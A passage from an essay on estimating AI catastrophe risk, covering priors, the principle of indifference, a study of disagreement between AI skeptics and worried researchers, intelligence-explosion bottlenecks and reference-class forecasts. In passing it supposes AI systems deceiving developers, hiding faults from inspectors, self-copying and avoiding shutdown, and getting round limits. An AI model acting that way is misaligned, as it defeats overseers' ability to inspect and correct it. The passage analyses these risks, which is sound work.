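| Quantity we spread our belief evenly over | Range | Chance of a side under 1 metre |
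|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 m | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 m² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 m³ | 1/8 |

The question is the same in every row, because a cube with sides under 1 metre also has faces under 1 square metre and a volume under 1 cubic metre. *Typical Worlds* (2019) retells the story, though it mistakenly gives 1/4 as the answer for volume. It concludes that the way people find it natural to divide the possibilities often depends on what they are interested in.

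The problem affects AI forecasts too. Suppose all we know about a future economy run by AI is that it will take between 1 and 20 years to double. If we spread our belief evenly over doubling times, the chance of doubling in under 5 years is 4/19, or 21%. If we spread it evenly over the number of doublings per year, which runs from 0.05 to 1, the chance is 0.8/0.95, or 84%. A forecaster could claim to be assuming nothing in either case.

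Indifference works well for dice, because the six faces are alike and we know roughly how dice fall. *Against Self-Location* (2024) describes this approach, in which people try to divide the possibilities in a way that matches the symmetries of the process that produces the outcome. It also criticises a version of the principle for people who don't know which of several similar observers they are. A defender of that version saw an advantage in its specifying how to divide the possibilities, but the paper replies that writing a division into a rule doesn't make it the right one. To find the right division for AI, we'd need to know how its development leads to good and bad outcomes, and someone who rejects every past case has given up most of the evidence about that.

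*The Principles of Probability* (2025) says the standard mathematics of probability can't distinguish valid uses of the principle of indifference from invalid ones, so it gives the principle an exact form within a system of inductive logic. Even in that form, the principle requires our information about each possibility to be equivalent, and our information about survival and extinction isn't. We know, for example, that the people building AI would prefer to survive.

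### Whether total uncertainty means 50%

Scott Alexander's reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten included the rule that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?" That looks harmless, since the words are made up, but nobody can apply the rule to every statement. Add another made-up word:

1. We know nothing about whether bloxors are greeblic or whether they are plonky.
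2. By the rule, "bloxors are greeblic and plonky" gets 50%, and so does "bloxors are greeblic but not plonky".
3. These two statements can't both be true, and one of them must be true if bloxors are greeblic.
4. So the chance that bloxors are greeblic is 50% + 50% = 100%, which contradicts the rule.

Alexander could restrict the rule to simple statements, but what counts as simple depends on our vocabulary. "AI causes human extinction" is a short statement, yet it covers people using AI to kill everyone, AI doing so intentionally and AI doing so by accident. If we instead give each of these three possibilities 50%, the total is 150%.

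Alexander refused to give equal weight to every possible ending of his starship story, because some endings are much more specific than others. But even when a list has only two outcomes, one can be much more specific than the other.

He's more convincing when he says that anyone who gives a figure other than 50% needs a specific case for it. That is a good answer to someone who concludes "it's unlikely" from "nobody knows". But 50% needs a case too, and someone who is totally uncertain has no case for any figure.

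### Ranges of probability

If no single prior is defensible, we can use a range. Suppose someone accepts every prior from 1% to 50%. If she gives a precedent a weight of w = 0.4, her credence ranges from 0.6% to 30% with the reassuring precedent and from 21% to 50% with the alarming one. This is more honest than picking one prior and hiding the choice. Novelty also widens the range, because it lowers w.

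The ends of the range also need a justification, because someone who says the risk is at least 1% and at most 50% is claiming to know something. Complete ignorance would seem to allow every probability between 0 and 100%, but ordinary evidence can't narrow that range. Suppose researchers make a discovery that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it's safe. A prior of 1% rises to about 9%, and a prior of 0.1% rises to about 1%. But the range also includes priors so small that they stay close to zero, and others that were already close to 100%, so after the discovery it still covers everything between 0 and 100%.

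A range of probabilities can also leave a decision open. If a safety measure is worth its cost only when the risk is above 2%, a government that puts the risk between 1% and 50% can't tell whether to adopt it. The government could add a rule, such as acting on the highest probability in the range, but that rule would reflect how cautious it wants to be rather than anything it knows about AI.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

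Novelty also makes it likely that our list of outcomes is incomplete. We can reserve some probability for the hypothesis that something not on the list will happen, which philosophers call the "catch-all".

Suppose someone gives 10% to AI deliberately killing everyone, 60% to AI remaining under human control and 30% to AI having little effect. She then decides that she has probably missed something, so she reserves 20% for outcomes she hasn't thought of and scales everything else down by a fifth. Deliberate killing now gets 8%. That is her total risk if none of the outcomes she missed are catastrophes, but if half of the reserved probability belongs to catastrophes, the total is 18%. Allowing for surprises could therefore lower or raise her estimate, depending on another prior about how likely a surprise is to be catastrophic.

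The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss this kind of unawareness in their book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). People can't control which possibilities occur to them, but they seem to learn which situations tend to produce new ones. A chess player in an unfamiliar opening has good reason to expect moves she hasn't considered. Similarly, we should probably reserve more probability for surprises about AI than about next year's car sales. But we should do so because earlier technologies surprised people, so this is an argument from precedent too.

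Unknown possibilities may not take the same proportion of probability from every known one, so they could change how the known ones rank. Some economists have proposed a rule like equal proportions for people who become aware of a new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson argue that it doesn't hold in general, because a new possibility can favour one old hypothesis over another. If a detective suspects the cook and the gardener equally, and then realises that there could be a tunnel from the greenhouse, the gardener should start to look more suspicious.

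*But AI is Different* quotes a related question from Dwarkesh Patel. If someone clever can always come up with a new consideration that changes our main conclusions about AI, how much should we change our minds after hearing the latest compelling story? We should probably change our minds less than we feel inclined to at the time, whether the story is comforting or frightening.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

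Some people think that even complete ignorance about AI should make us expect one outcome more than another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) contains good examples of this view. The study had eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics argue with each other for eight weeks.

The worried participants thought that few possible outcomes suit humans. One called the preservation of human civilisation a "very narrow and delicate target" that AI would very probably miss unless people directed it there. The skeptics thought extinction was the narrow target. One wrote that AI could lead to almost infinitely many futures, and that worried people find the terrible ones much easier to imagine. The same skeptic added that people who kill cockroaches in their homes don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

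Suppose an AI system could have any of 1,000 goals. Ten of them require humans to survive, ten require humans to die out, and the other 980 have nothing to do with humans. A pessimist may say that 990 of the goals lead to catastrophe and put the risk at 99%, while a skeptic may say that only ten do and put it at 1%. They agree on how many goals there are of each kind but disagree about what an AI system would do to people if its goal were, say, to calculate as many digits of pi as possible.

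The worried participants answered that such a system would want the resources people use and might treat people as a threat to its control of them. Skeptics answered that violence is costly and risky, and that AI might be indifferent to us. These are claims about how AI would behave, and past cases bear on them. Humans have driven many species to extinction without intending to, usually by hunting them or taking their land, while other species, such as cockroaches, are doing well.

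Both counts also assume that all 1,000 goals are equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. Developers don't choose a system's goal at random. One skeptic expected AI to pick up human values because people train it on human data. A worried participant replied that a system can imitate human behaviour without working like a human internally, and may then behave very differently in a new situation. This dispute is more useful than the one about counting, but it's about how AI training works, so neither person is arguing from ignorance.

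The two groups also tended to multiply the probabilities of different events. A worried participant observed that skeptics list everything that has to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people list everything that has to go right for it to survive. The participant called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". If each list has five steps, each with a 50% chance, the skeptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the worried people's method gives 97%.

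The skeptics' method assumes that everyone is safe if any one of the five steps fails to happen, while the worried people's method assumes that everyone dies if any one thing goes wrong. We can't tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how AI disasters unfold. Both calculations also need to account for how one step changes the probability of another. For example, an AI system that has already deceived its developers is probably more likely to escape their control.

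### Unequal stakes

Luci, the self-described AI agent who commented on *But AI is Different*, also argues that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when the stakes are unequal. People may lose everything if they aren't careful enough, but only some time and money if they are too careful.

Skeptics in the 2024 study took this argument seriously. One of them, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Claire, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a billion. But when participants listed the best arguments for concern, Claire included the one that people should prepare for the worst because nobody knows what AI will be capable of. Another skeptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

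The argument is about what to do, and it doesn't change how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. It's worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% should buy it and still believe she'll almost certainly never need it, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

Justifying caution still requires some estimate of the probability. If it were one in a billion, the precaution would cost $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $1. Justifying caution also requires a view of what people would give up by being careful. Cowen, for one, wouldn't accept that they would lose little by delay. Extinction is probably much worse than a delay, but that is a judgement about the stakes and doesn't follow from ignorance.

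### How far priors drive the dispute

The 2024 study, which Rosenberg and colleagues ran in April and May 2023, provides some evidence about how much of the real disagreement comes from priors. All eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers started recruiting them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

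Skeptics and worried participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100. They read background material and debated on a forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

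| | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the initial gap doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. It is more interesting that the gap hardly closed. Not all of this small change came from persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously that spring.

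The groups probably didn't simply misunderstand each other. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each gave roughly the ones the other side gave for itself. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried participants.

Different expectations about the next few years explain little of the gap either. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 developments that might change people's minds by 2030. One of the best was evaluators finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For a typical pair of opponents, learning whether this had happened would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

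Priors matter so much here because a very low one takes strong evidence to overcome. To get from 0.12% to 20%, the median skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Two months of conversation rarely provide evidence that strong. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly observe that the groups began with different priors and got little new evidence about AI from discussion.

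Priors don't fully explain the disagreement, though. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The worried group saw a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the skeptics saw a 30% chance. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about how quickly change will come. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what leading proponents and critics of AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast, finds that disagreements about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions rather than morality. Beliefs about causes can still depend on a prior, such as one about how quickly societies change.

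The forecasts were also unstable. In one question, participants imagined that AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the worried group treated this as one of the most alarming things that could happen. But when they spent about an hour on a more rigorous version of the question, the median participant treated it as a reason to worry less about existential catastrophe.

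Commenters under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study disagree about which side has to prove its case. One suggests that skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while worried people need long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history. Another replies that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people who have forecast well is a very bad sign. This warning is reasonable, but it relies on how such arguments have done in the past, so a person who rejects every precedent can't use it.

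The participants' starting points depended on precedents as well. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group tended to start from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The worried group also said that AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a useful guide, yet one member lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

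So the study doesn't show what people believe after rejecting every precedent, because these people had mostly rejected the other side's precedents. The apparent difference in their priors may partly be a difference in which past cases they trust. One worried participant remarked that different reference classes lead to different priors, which should at least make people doubt an extremely confident starting point. Someone who thinks AI is too new for any precedent has even less reason to start from a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, or from near-certain extinction.

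## Confining the novelty to named mechanisms

Rejecting every precedent leaves people with very little to base a probability on, so it makes sense to reject as little as possible. A past case usually supports several inferences, and each relies on particular causes. If AI changes one of those causes, we can drop the inferences that depend on it and keep the rest. A family that replaces a petrol car with an electric one can no longer use its old records to predict fuel costs, but it can still use them to predict how long the drive to work will take.

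### When the behaviour underneath changes

Economists know a version of this idea as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a regularity in economic data can fail when a government tries to use it, because people change the behaviour that produced it.

One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. Economic models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. Lucas explained the pattern with sellers who see the price of their own goods but not prices in general. When that price rises, a seller can't tell whether her goods have become more popular or everything is getting dearer, so she produces a little more. A simplified version of his equation is:

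output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2%. If inflation turns out to be 6%, output is 2% above normal. But if inflation stays at 6%, sellers come to expect it, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and output goes back to normal.

Lucas thought models based on the old data made good short-term forecasts, but he objected to using them to compare long-term policies. He also considered which parts of b a new policy would change. Sellers respond less to a price rise when prices in general are erratic, so b would fall if the policy made inflation more erratic. But b also depends on how easily sellers can store their goods, which he expected to stay fairly stable.

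A theory of the changed behaviour can sometimes also provide a new estimate. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit might have several times the effect that earlier work suggested if firms expected it to be temporary, since they would have a reason to invest before it ended. An economist who said only that the policy was unprecedented couldn't have worked this out or known which old forecasts to keep.

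### Moore's Law with faster researchers

Yudkowsky applies the critique to AI in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His example is Moore's Law, the long-running trend for chips to improve at a steady rate, which he takes to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had shown him a chart on which the trend continued unchanged until a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil explained that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought the trend depended on the engineers, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend. He offers this calculation:

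1. Human researchers, whose brains run at a constant speed, double computing speed in 18 months.
2. Suppose the researchers are programs that run on the newest computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next one takes 9 months.
3. The one after that takes 4.5 months, and so on.
4. The total is 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

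Computers can't be infinitely fast, so the calculation must go wrong somewhere. Yudkowsky treats this as a hint that we might doubt the shape of the curve even before physical limits matter. He wants to keep only the qualitative prediction that chips will improve faster than they do now once the researchers run on them.

The calculation assumes, for one thing, that thinking takes up all 18 months. If nine of those months are instead spent building factories and waiting for equipment, and this part doesn't speed up, the doublings take 18 months, 13.5, 11.25 and so on, but never less than 9. Progress still speeds up, as Yudkowsky predicts, but it never becomes more than twice as fast as at the start, and nothing special happens after 36 months.

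It also assumes that each doubling is no harder than the last. Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips, though computing power grew even faster. The 18-month trend therefore relied on growing research effort, and some of the AI researchers' extra speed would only offset the increasing difficulty of the problems.

He considers the objection that we can count transistors but can't directly measure things like knowledge or the difficulty of a problem. He replies with an extreme case, minds that run a million times as fast as ours and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be odd to expect such minds to take exactly 18 months to develop their next generation of chips. This is a good reason to doubt the 18-month figure, but it doesn't provide a new one. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

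Yudkowsky also suggests escaping reference class tennis by looking for one causal model that fits many precedents. For example, giving the same chess program exponentially more computing power improves its rating only at a steady rate. But a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 500 points higher than IBM's Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power. If we ask which of these precedents AI will resemble, they seem to compete. A model with separate terms for hardware and methods can fit both, and we can then ask whether AI would change the hardware or the methods.

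### Carrying a result from one place to another

Two computer scientists, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a mathematical account of when a result from one population applies to another. In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can use what Pearl and Bareinboim call a transport formula:

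P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, such as recovery, z is an age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The term do(x) means that the researchers give people the treatment instead of observing who chooses it. The formula multiplies each age group's chance of recovery in the Los Angeles trial by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the results.

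Suppose 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones recover with the treatment. If three quarters of people in Los Angeles are in the younger group, the recovery rate there is 70% (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%). If only half of New Yorkers are, the rate there is 60%, which we can calculate from the trial's results even though the cities differ.

The formula requires the effect at each age to be the same in both cities. The researchers also need to know the age distribution of New York's population, and their trial must have included every relevant age group, since otherwise some New Yorkers would fall outside the ages studied.

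The first requirement can fail if z is the wrong variable. Suppose the trial recorded people's skill in a language instead of their age, and New Yorkers speak it better. If they learn it younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. If they speak it better because they are older, the result needs adjusting. The same records could fit both explanations, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that we need to know what causes the difference, which statistics alone may not tell us.

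The formula also fails if the treatment changes z. For example, if a drug prevents heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol, it would be wrong to use New Yorkers' ordinary cholesterol levels as the weights, because the drug will change those levels. Similarly, a forecaster who adjusts a precedent for how strictly governments regulate AI today may go wrong, because AI accidents could lead governments to regulate it more strictly.

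Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing a diagram of causes and marking every variable that might work differently in the new population. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that it works the same way. In formal terms, the total novelty claim amounts to marking every variable, so that nothing carries over and the new population has to be studied from scratch.

They also notice that researchers find it safer to list reasons why a result might not carry over than to say when it would, and so "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". "AI is different" is a threat in this sense. Anyone who says it and then makes a forecast is still assuming that some things will stay the same, and it would help to know which.

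The comparison with medical trials is limited because nobody has run a trial of electrification on hundreds of economies, and we don't know what values of z advanced AI will have. The formula is useful here mainly because it shows what someone has to specify before applying an old result to a new case.

### A worked example of adoption

The same reasoning can give a forecast of how quickly AI will spread. Suppose an earlier technology took 30 years to transform an industry, in three consecutive stages. All the figures are invented.

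| Stage | Earlier technology | AI, if it speeds up only the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing usable products | 5 years | 5 years |
| Replacing equipment | 10 years | 10 years |
| Reorganising work | 15 years | 5 years |
| Total | 30 years | 20 years |

Someone who thinks AI is just like the earlier technology will estimate 30 years, while someone who rejects the precedent has no estimate. Someone who thinks AI can help managers redesign their firms can change the estimate for the last stage and keep the other two. The five-year estimate for that stage still needs evidence, perhaps from how quickly firms reorganise when they have good advice.

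Even if AI eliminated the last stage, the total would be 15 years. A forecast of five years would need a further argument that AI also removes the ten years spent replacing equipment. That may be true in offices, where many people already have the computers they need, but it's less likely in a steelworks.

The time saved also depends on whether the stages overlap. If firms could replace equipment and reorganise at the same time, the earlier technology would have taken only 20 years, because the ten years of replacement would fit within the fifteen of reorganisation. With AI, the total would be 15 years, because replacing equipment would now take longer than reorganising. The same ten-year cut to reorganisation would therefore save only five years.

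### What breaks and what survives

The same sorting works for other precedents, including some that people use to argue for pessimism.

| Precedent | Feature of AI that may break it | Inference lost | Inference kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law | AI researchers would run on the chips they improve | Computing speed will keep doubling every 18 months | Better chips need new factories, which take years to build |
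| Electrification of factories | AI can advise firms on how to reorganise | Reorganising work will take decades | The largest gains come after firms reorganise |
| Steamboat boilers | A capable system may hide its faults from inspectors | Inspections and repairs will make AI safe | Competing firms neglect safety until regulators make them pay for accidents |
| Farm machinery | AI may do nearly all work more cheaply than people | Workers who lose their jobs will find others at similar pay | Workers who lose their jobs will ask politicians for help |
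| Human evolution | Developers can test a system during training and correct it | AI will stray from its training goal as far as humans strayed from theirs | Selecting for behaviour doesn't settle what the resulting mind will want |

People dispute most of the features in the second column. If researchers find a reliable way to detect hidden faults, for example, the record of boilers becomes more reassuring again. The inferences in the last column can also fail if AI differs in some other relevant way. A company that builds its whole business around AI from the start has nothing to reorganise, so the history of electrification is a weaker guide to its prospects than to those of an old bank.

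### Whether intelligence removes every bottleneck

Someone could object that this sorting won't work for AI, because intelligence helps with nearly every kind of obstacle. Yudkowsky points out that uranium in a reactor won't try to push out the rod that slows the reaction, whereas an AI system may look for a way round whatever limits it. If enough intelligence can get round anything, no precedent that involves an obstacle applies to AI, and nobody can confine the novelty to a few inferences.

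Intelligent agents look for ways around obstacles but don't always find them, and more thinking can't quickly solve some obstacles, such as the time bread takes to bake. If AI has an independent 80% chance of getting past each of four obstacles, it has only a 41% chance of getting past all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), though success with one would probably make success with the next more likely. Someone who expects AI to overcome every obstacle needs a reason for each.

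Researchers have recently tried to give such reasons for a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more or better chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, discuss the main obstacles one at a time. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think an explosion of this kind is possible but call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

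**Harder ideas.** In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research. AI might escape this trend because better software also provides more researchers. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each one takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months.

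Chan and colleagues describe this balance with a number r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it's below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three fields of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The Lucas critique applies to this estimate too, because the estimate comes from years in which people did the research and the supply of computing power kept growing. Forethought, a research organisation, concedes in an essay on data that algorithms might improve only half as fast if the computing power for training stopped growing, and that this would halve r. The range would then fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, and progress would fade at every value in it.

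*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how one weak link can limit recursive self-improvement. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its two links. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capabilities by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up the search by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Progress accelerates by itself only if the loop's strength plus the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones is more than 1. If a shortage of computing power cuts the second link to 0.1, the loop's strength falls to 0.08, even though the first link is unchanged.

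Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate by itself. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%. They say the gain has been rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

**Computing power.** AI researchers need computing power, or compute, to run experiments. Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that a shortage of it would stop an explosion early, using a formula that economists apply to factories. With equal weights, it is:

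speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute and L is AI research labour, both set to 1 today, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the second term shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1 the speed can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). Epoch used a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, the formula implies that even an unlimited number of AI researchers couldn't make software progress more than about six times as fast as it is today.

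Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes applying estimates from factories to AI research. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to equipment often varies only by a factor of about two, and the studies account for extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers could also learn from smaller experiments, an option with no clear equivalent in a washing machine factory. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's speed.

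This is a good local novelty claim, but part of the precedent still applies. Even if ρ is zero and there's no ceiling, adding researchers while compute stays fixed helps less and less. The new range for ρ is less well supported than the criticism of the old one, because it depends largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite limited compute at 10–40%, where an explosion means a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

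Forethought also argues that if progress needed experiments close to the size of the largest models, it should have slowed over the past decade, because those models grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. But that supply also grew a great deal, so the past decade doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Direct evidence hasn't settled the question either. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that compute and research labour can replace each other fairly well in one statistical model, but that each needs the other in a second, which accounts for the growing size of the leading AI models.

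Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even today's rate of AI progress after 2028. AI systems can also learn from their own attempts when a computer can quickly check the results, as in mathematics and programming, but checking an idea in biology may take a slow experiment.

Forethought notes that today's AI systems understand current methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, it will have no such writing to learn from, so it might match human researchers on the old methods but fall behind them on the new ones. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, because every later generation of AI would have much the same handicap.

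That works if the handicap stays the same. In the example with doublings of 12, 9 and 6.75 months, making each one 50% longer gives 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, which is still an acceleration. But if the handicap grew by a third with each generation, the doubling times would stop shrinking (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). Forethought gives reasons to expect the handicap to shrink instead, since better learning methods would eventually need less data, but nobody has measured this.

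**Work that only people can do.** If AI does 95% of a research project instantly and people must do the other 5% at their usual speed, the project goes only 20 times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such limits, but say there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues mention research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas, as one possibility.

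**Waiting.** Training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues calculate that with a tenfold speed-up, a year's worth of progress would take five weeks. Developers would then have to shorten training, make much larger gains with each new model or keep improving existing models. All of these may be possible, but Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far developers could take them.

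Even researchers who expect many of these obstacles to disappear expect some to remain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

The arguments for a fast explosion also rely on precedents. The estimates of r come from the history of AI research, and part of Forethought's case on compute is based on the last ten years of progress.

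An explosion in software could still leave obstacles elsewhere. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation still took time. But these obstacles don't always protect people. Even if AI sped up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, a virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In that case, the precedent that vaccination campaigns take a long time would still apply, and it would be a reason to worry.

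## What estimates precedents give when they are used anyway

Someone who wants a probability of extinction, rather than just a check on which inferences still hold despite AI's novelty, could turn many imperfect precedents into frequencies and see how far the results agree. Zach Freitas-Groff did this for superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He thought nobody had tried it before, largely because such AI really is unprecedented, and he offers the results as a rough starting point for others to adjust.

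He estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, and the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would control. Different ways of combining the precedents gave figures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction and from 5% to 60% for resources.

### Six reference classes

| Reference class | What he counted | Average chance of extinction in 50 years | Average share of resources in 50 years |
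|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | Animals that died out, and land and other resources that humans took | 6.7% | 6% |
| Earlier inventions | Inventions that seemed to threaten extinction, and ones that transformed society | 3.9% | 14% |
| Product defects | Problems with cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | |
| Current AI systems | Recorded accidents, and work that AI could automate | 0.07% | 31% |
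| Known extinction risks | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | |
| Governments and companies | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | | 20% |

Freitas-Groff started by weighting the estimates equally, then gave less weight to those that largely repeated each other and sometimes followed his intuition about which were most relevant. Overall, he gave the most weight to species, then to known extinction risks, and far less to the rest.

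The method of averaging matters even more than these choices. His ordinary weighted average for extinction is 3.75%, but his geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the odds, is about 0.03%. For example, two estimates of 10% and 0.001% have an ordinary average of 5% and a geometric mean of about 0.1%. The ordinary average makes sense for someone who thinks one of the classes is the right guide but doesn't know which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all the classes give noisy measurements of the same risk, which is hard to believe when they are as different as asteroids and meat recalls.

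Some of the averages contain mistakes, because they fall outside the range of the estimates they combine. The geometric mean for deaths from current AI systems is 0.139%, though the highest estimate is 0.104%. The average for AI's share of the economy is 31%, which is below the lowest estimate of 34%. The resource figures in particular need checking before anyone relies on them.

Car recalls and AI incidents are among the weaker reference classes. Manufacturers recall about 58% of car models within fifty years, but few of the defects behind those recalls resemble an AI system with the wrong goals. Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of an AI accident killing eight billion people by fitting curves to a database with at most a few dozen deadly incidents. Some curves give zero, while another gives about 1 in 10,000 a year. He says that none of them fits the data well and that he finds this class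 uninformative about extinction.

The resource estimates don't measure loss of human control. Freitas-Groff counts American government spending, about 44% of the economy, as resources controlled by a superhuman intelligence, because a government combines many minds. But the money that the government spends on pensions still goes to pensioners. Similarly, AI could run most of the economy on people's instructions, and Freitas-Groff accepts that this might even improve humanity's prospects. He expects the existential risk, which includes people permanently losing power, to fall between his extinction and resource estimates.

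### What happened to other species

About half of all species of megafauna (the largest land animals) and about two thirds of their genera (groups of closely related species) died out after humans reached them. The losses were 62–80% in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, and 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI will become powerful too quickly for people to adapt. He also projects, from the current state of threatened species, that 16% of mammal species will be extinct within a century.

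He then considers whether humans are typical. There are eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven haven't caused any extinctions. Dividing the human figure of 50% by eight gives an average of 6.25% of megafauna species per great ape species. Dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. The same extinctions can therefore support an estimate of 50%, 6% or 0.1%, depending on which animals we compare with AI.

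A pessimist would compare superhuman AI with humans, since the most capable species caused the extinctions. Freitas-Groff allows that this might be right, but quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to them. Greater intelligence alone doesn't seem to be enough for that. If humans became dominant because they could pass on knowledge through language, AI may have the same advantage, but counting extinct species such as mammoths and giant sloths can't confirm this.

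Speed is another problem, because humans probably caused hardly any extinctions in their first fifty years as a species. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the possibility that AI would be just as slow, and half to measuring time by computation, so that fifty years of superhuman AI would include at least as much thinking as all of human history. His average for this class therefore depends on a guess about AI's speed as well as on the record of extinctions.

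### No extinctions in 81 inventions

AI most obviously belongs to the class of inventions. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. His formula implies that he found 81. None caused extinction, but dividing zero by 81 would give a risk of exactly zero, as would dividing zero by one after a single harmless invention.

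Statisticians can avoid this by starting with a prior. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if we had already seen a extinctions and b survivals. After n real inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is:

a / (a + b + n)

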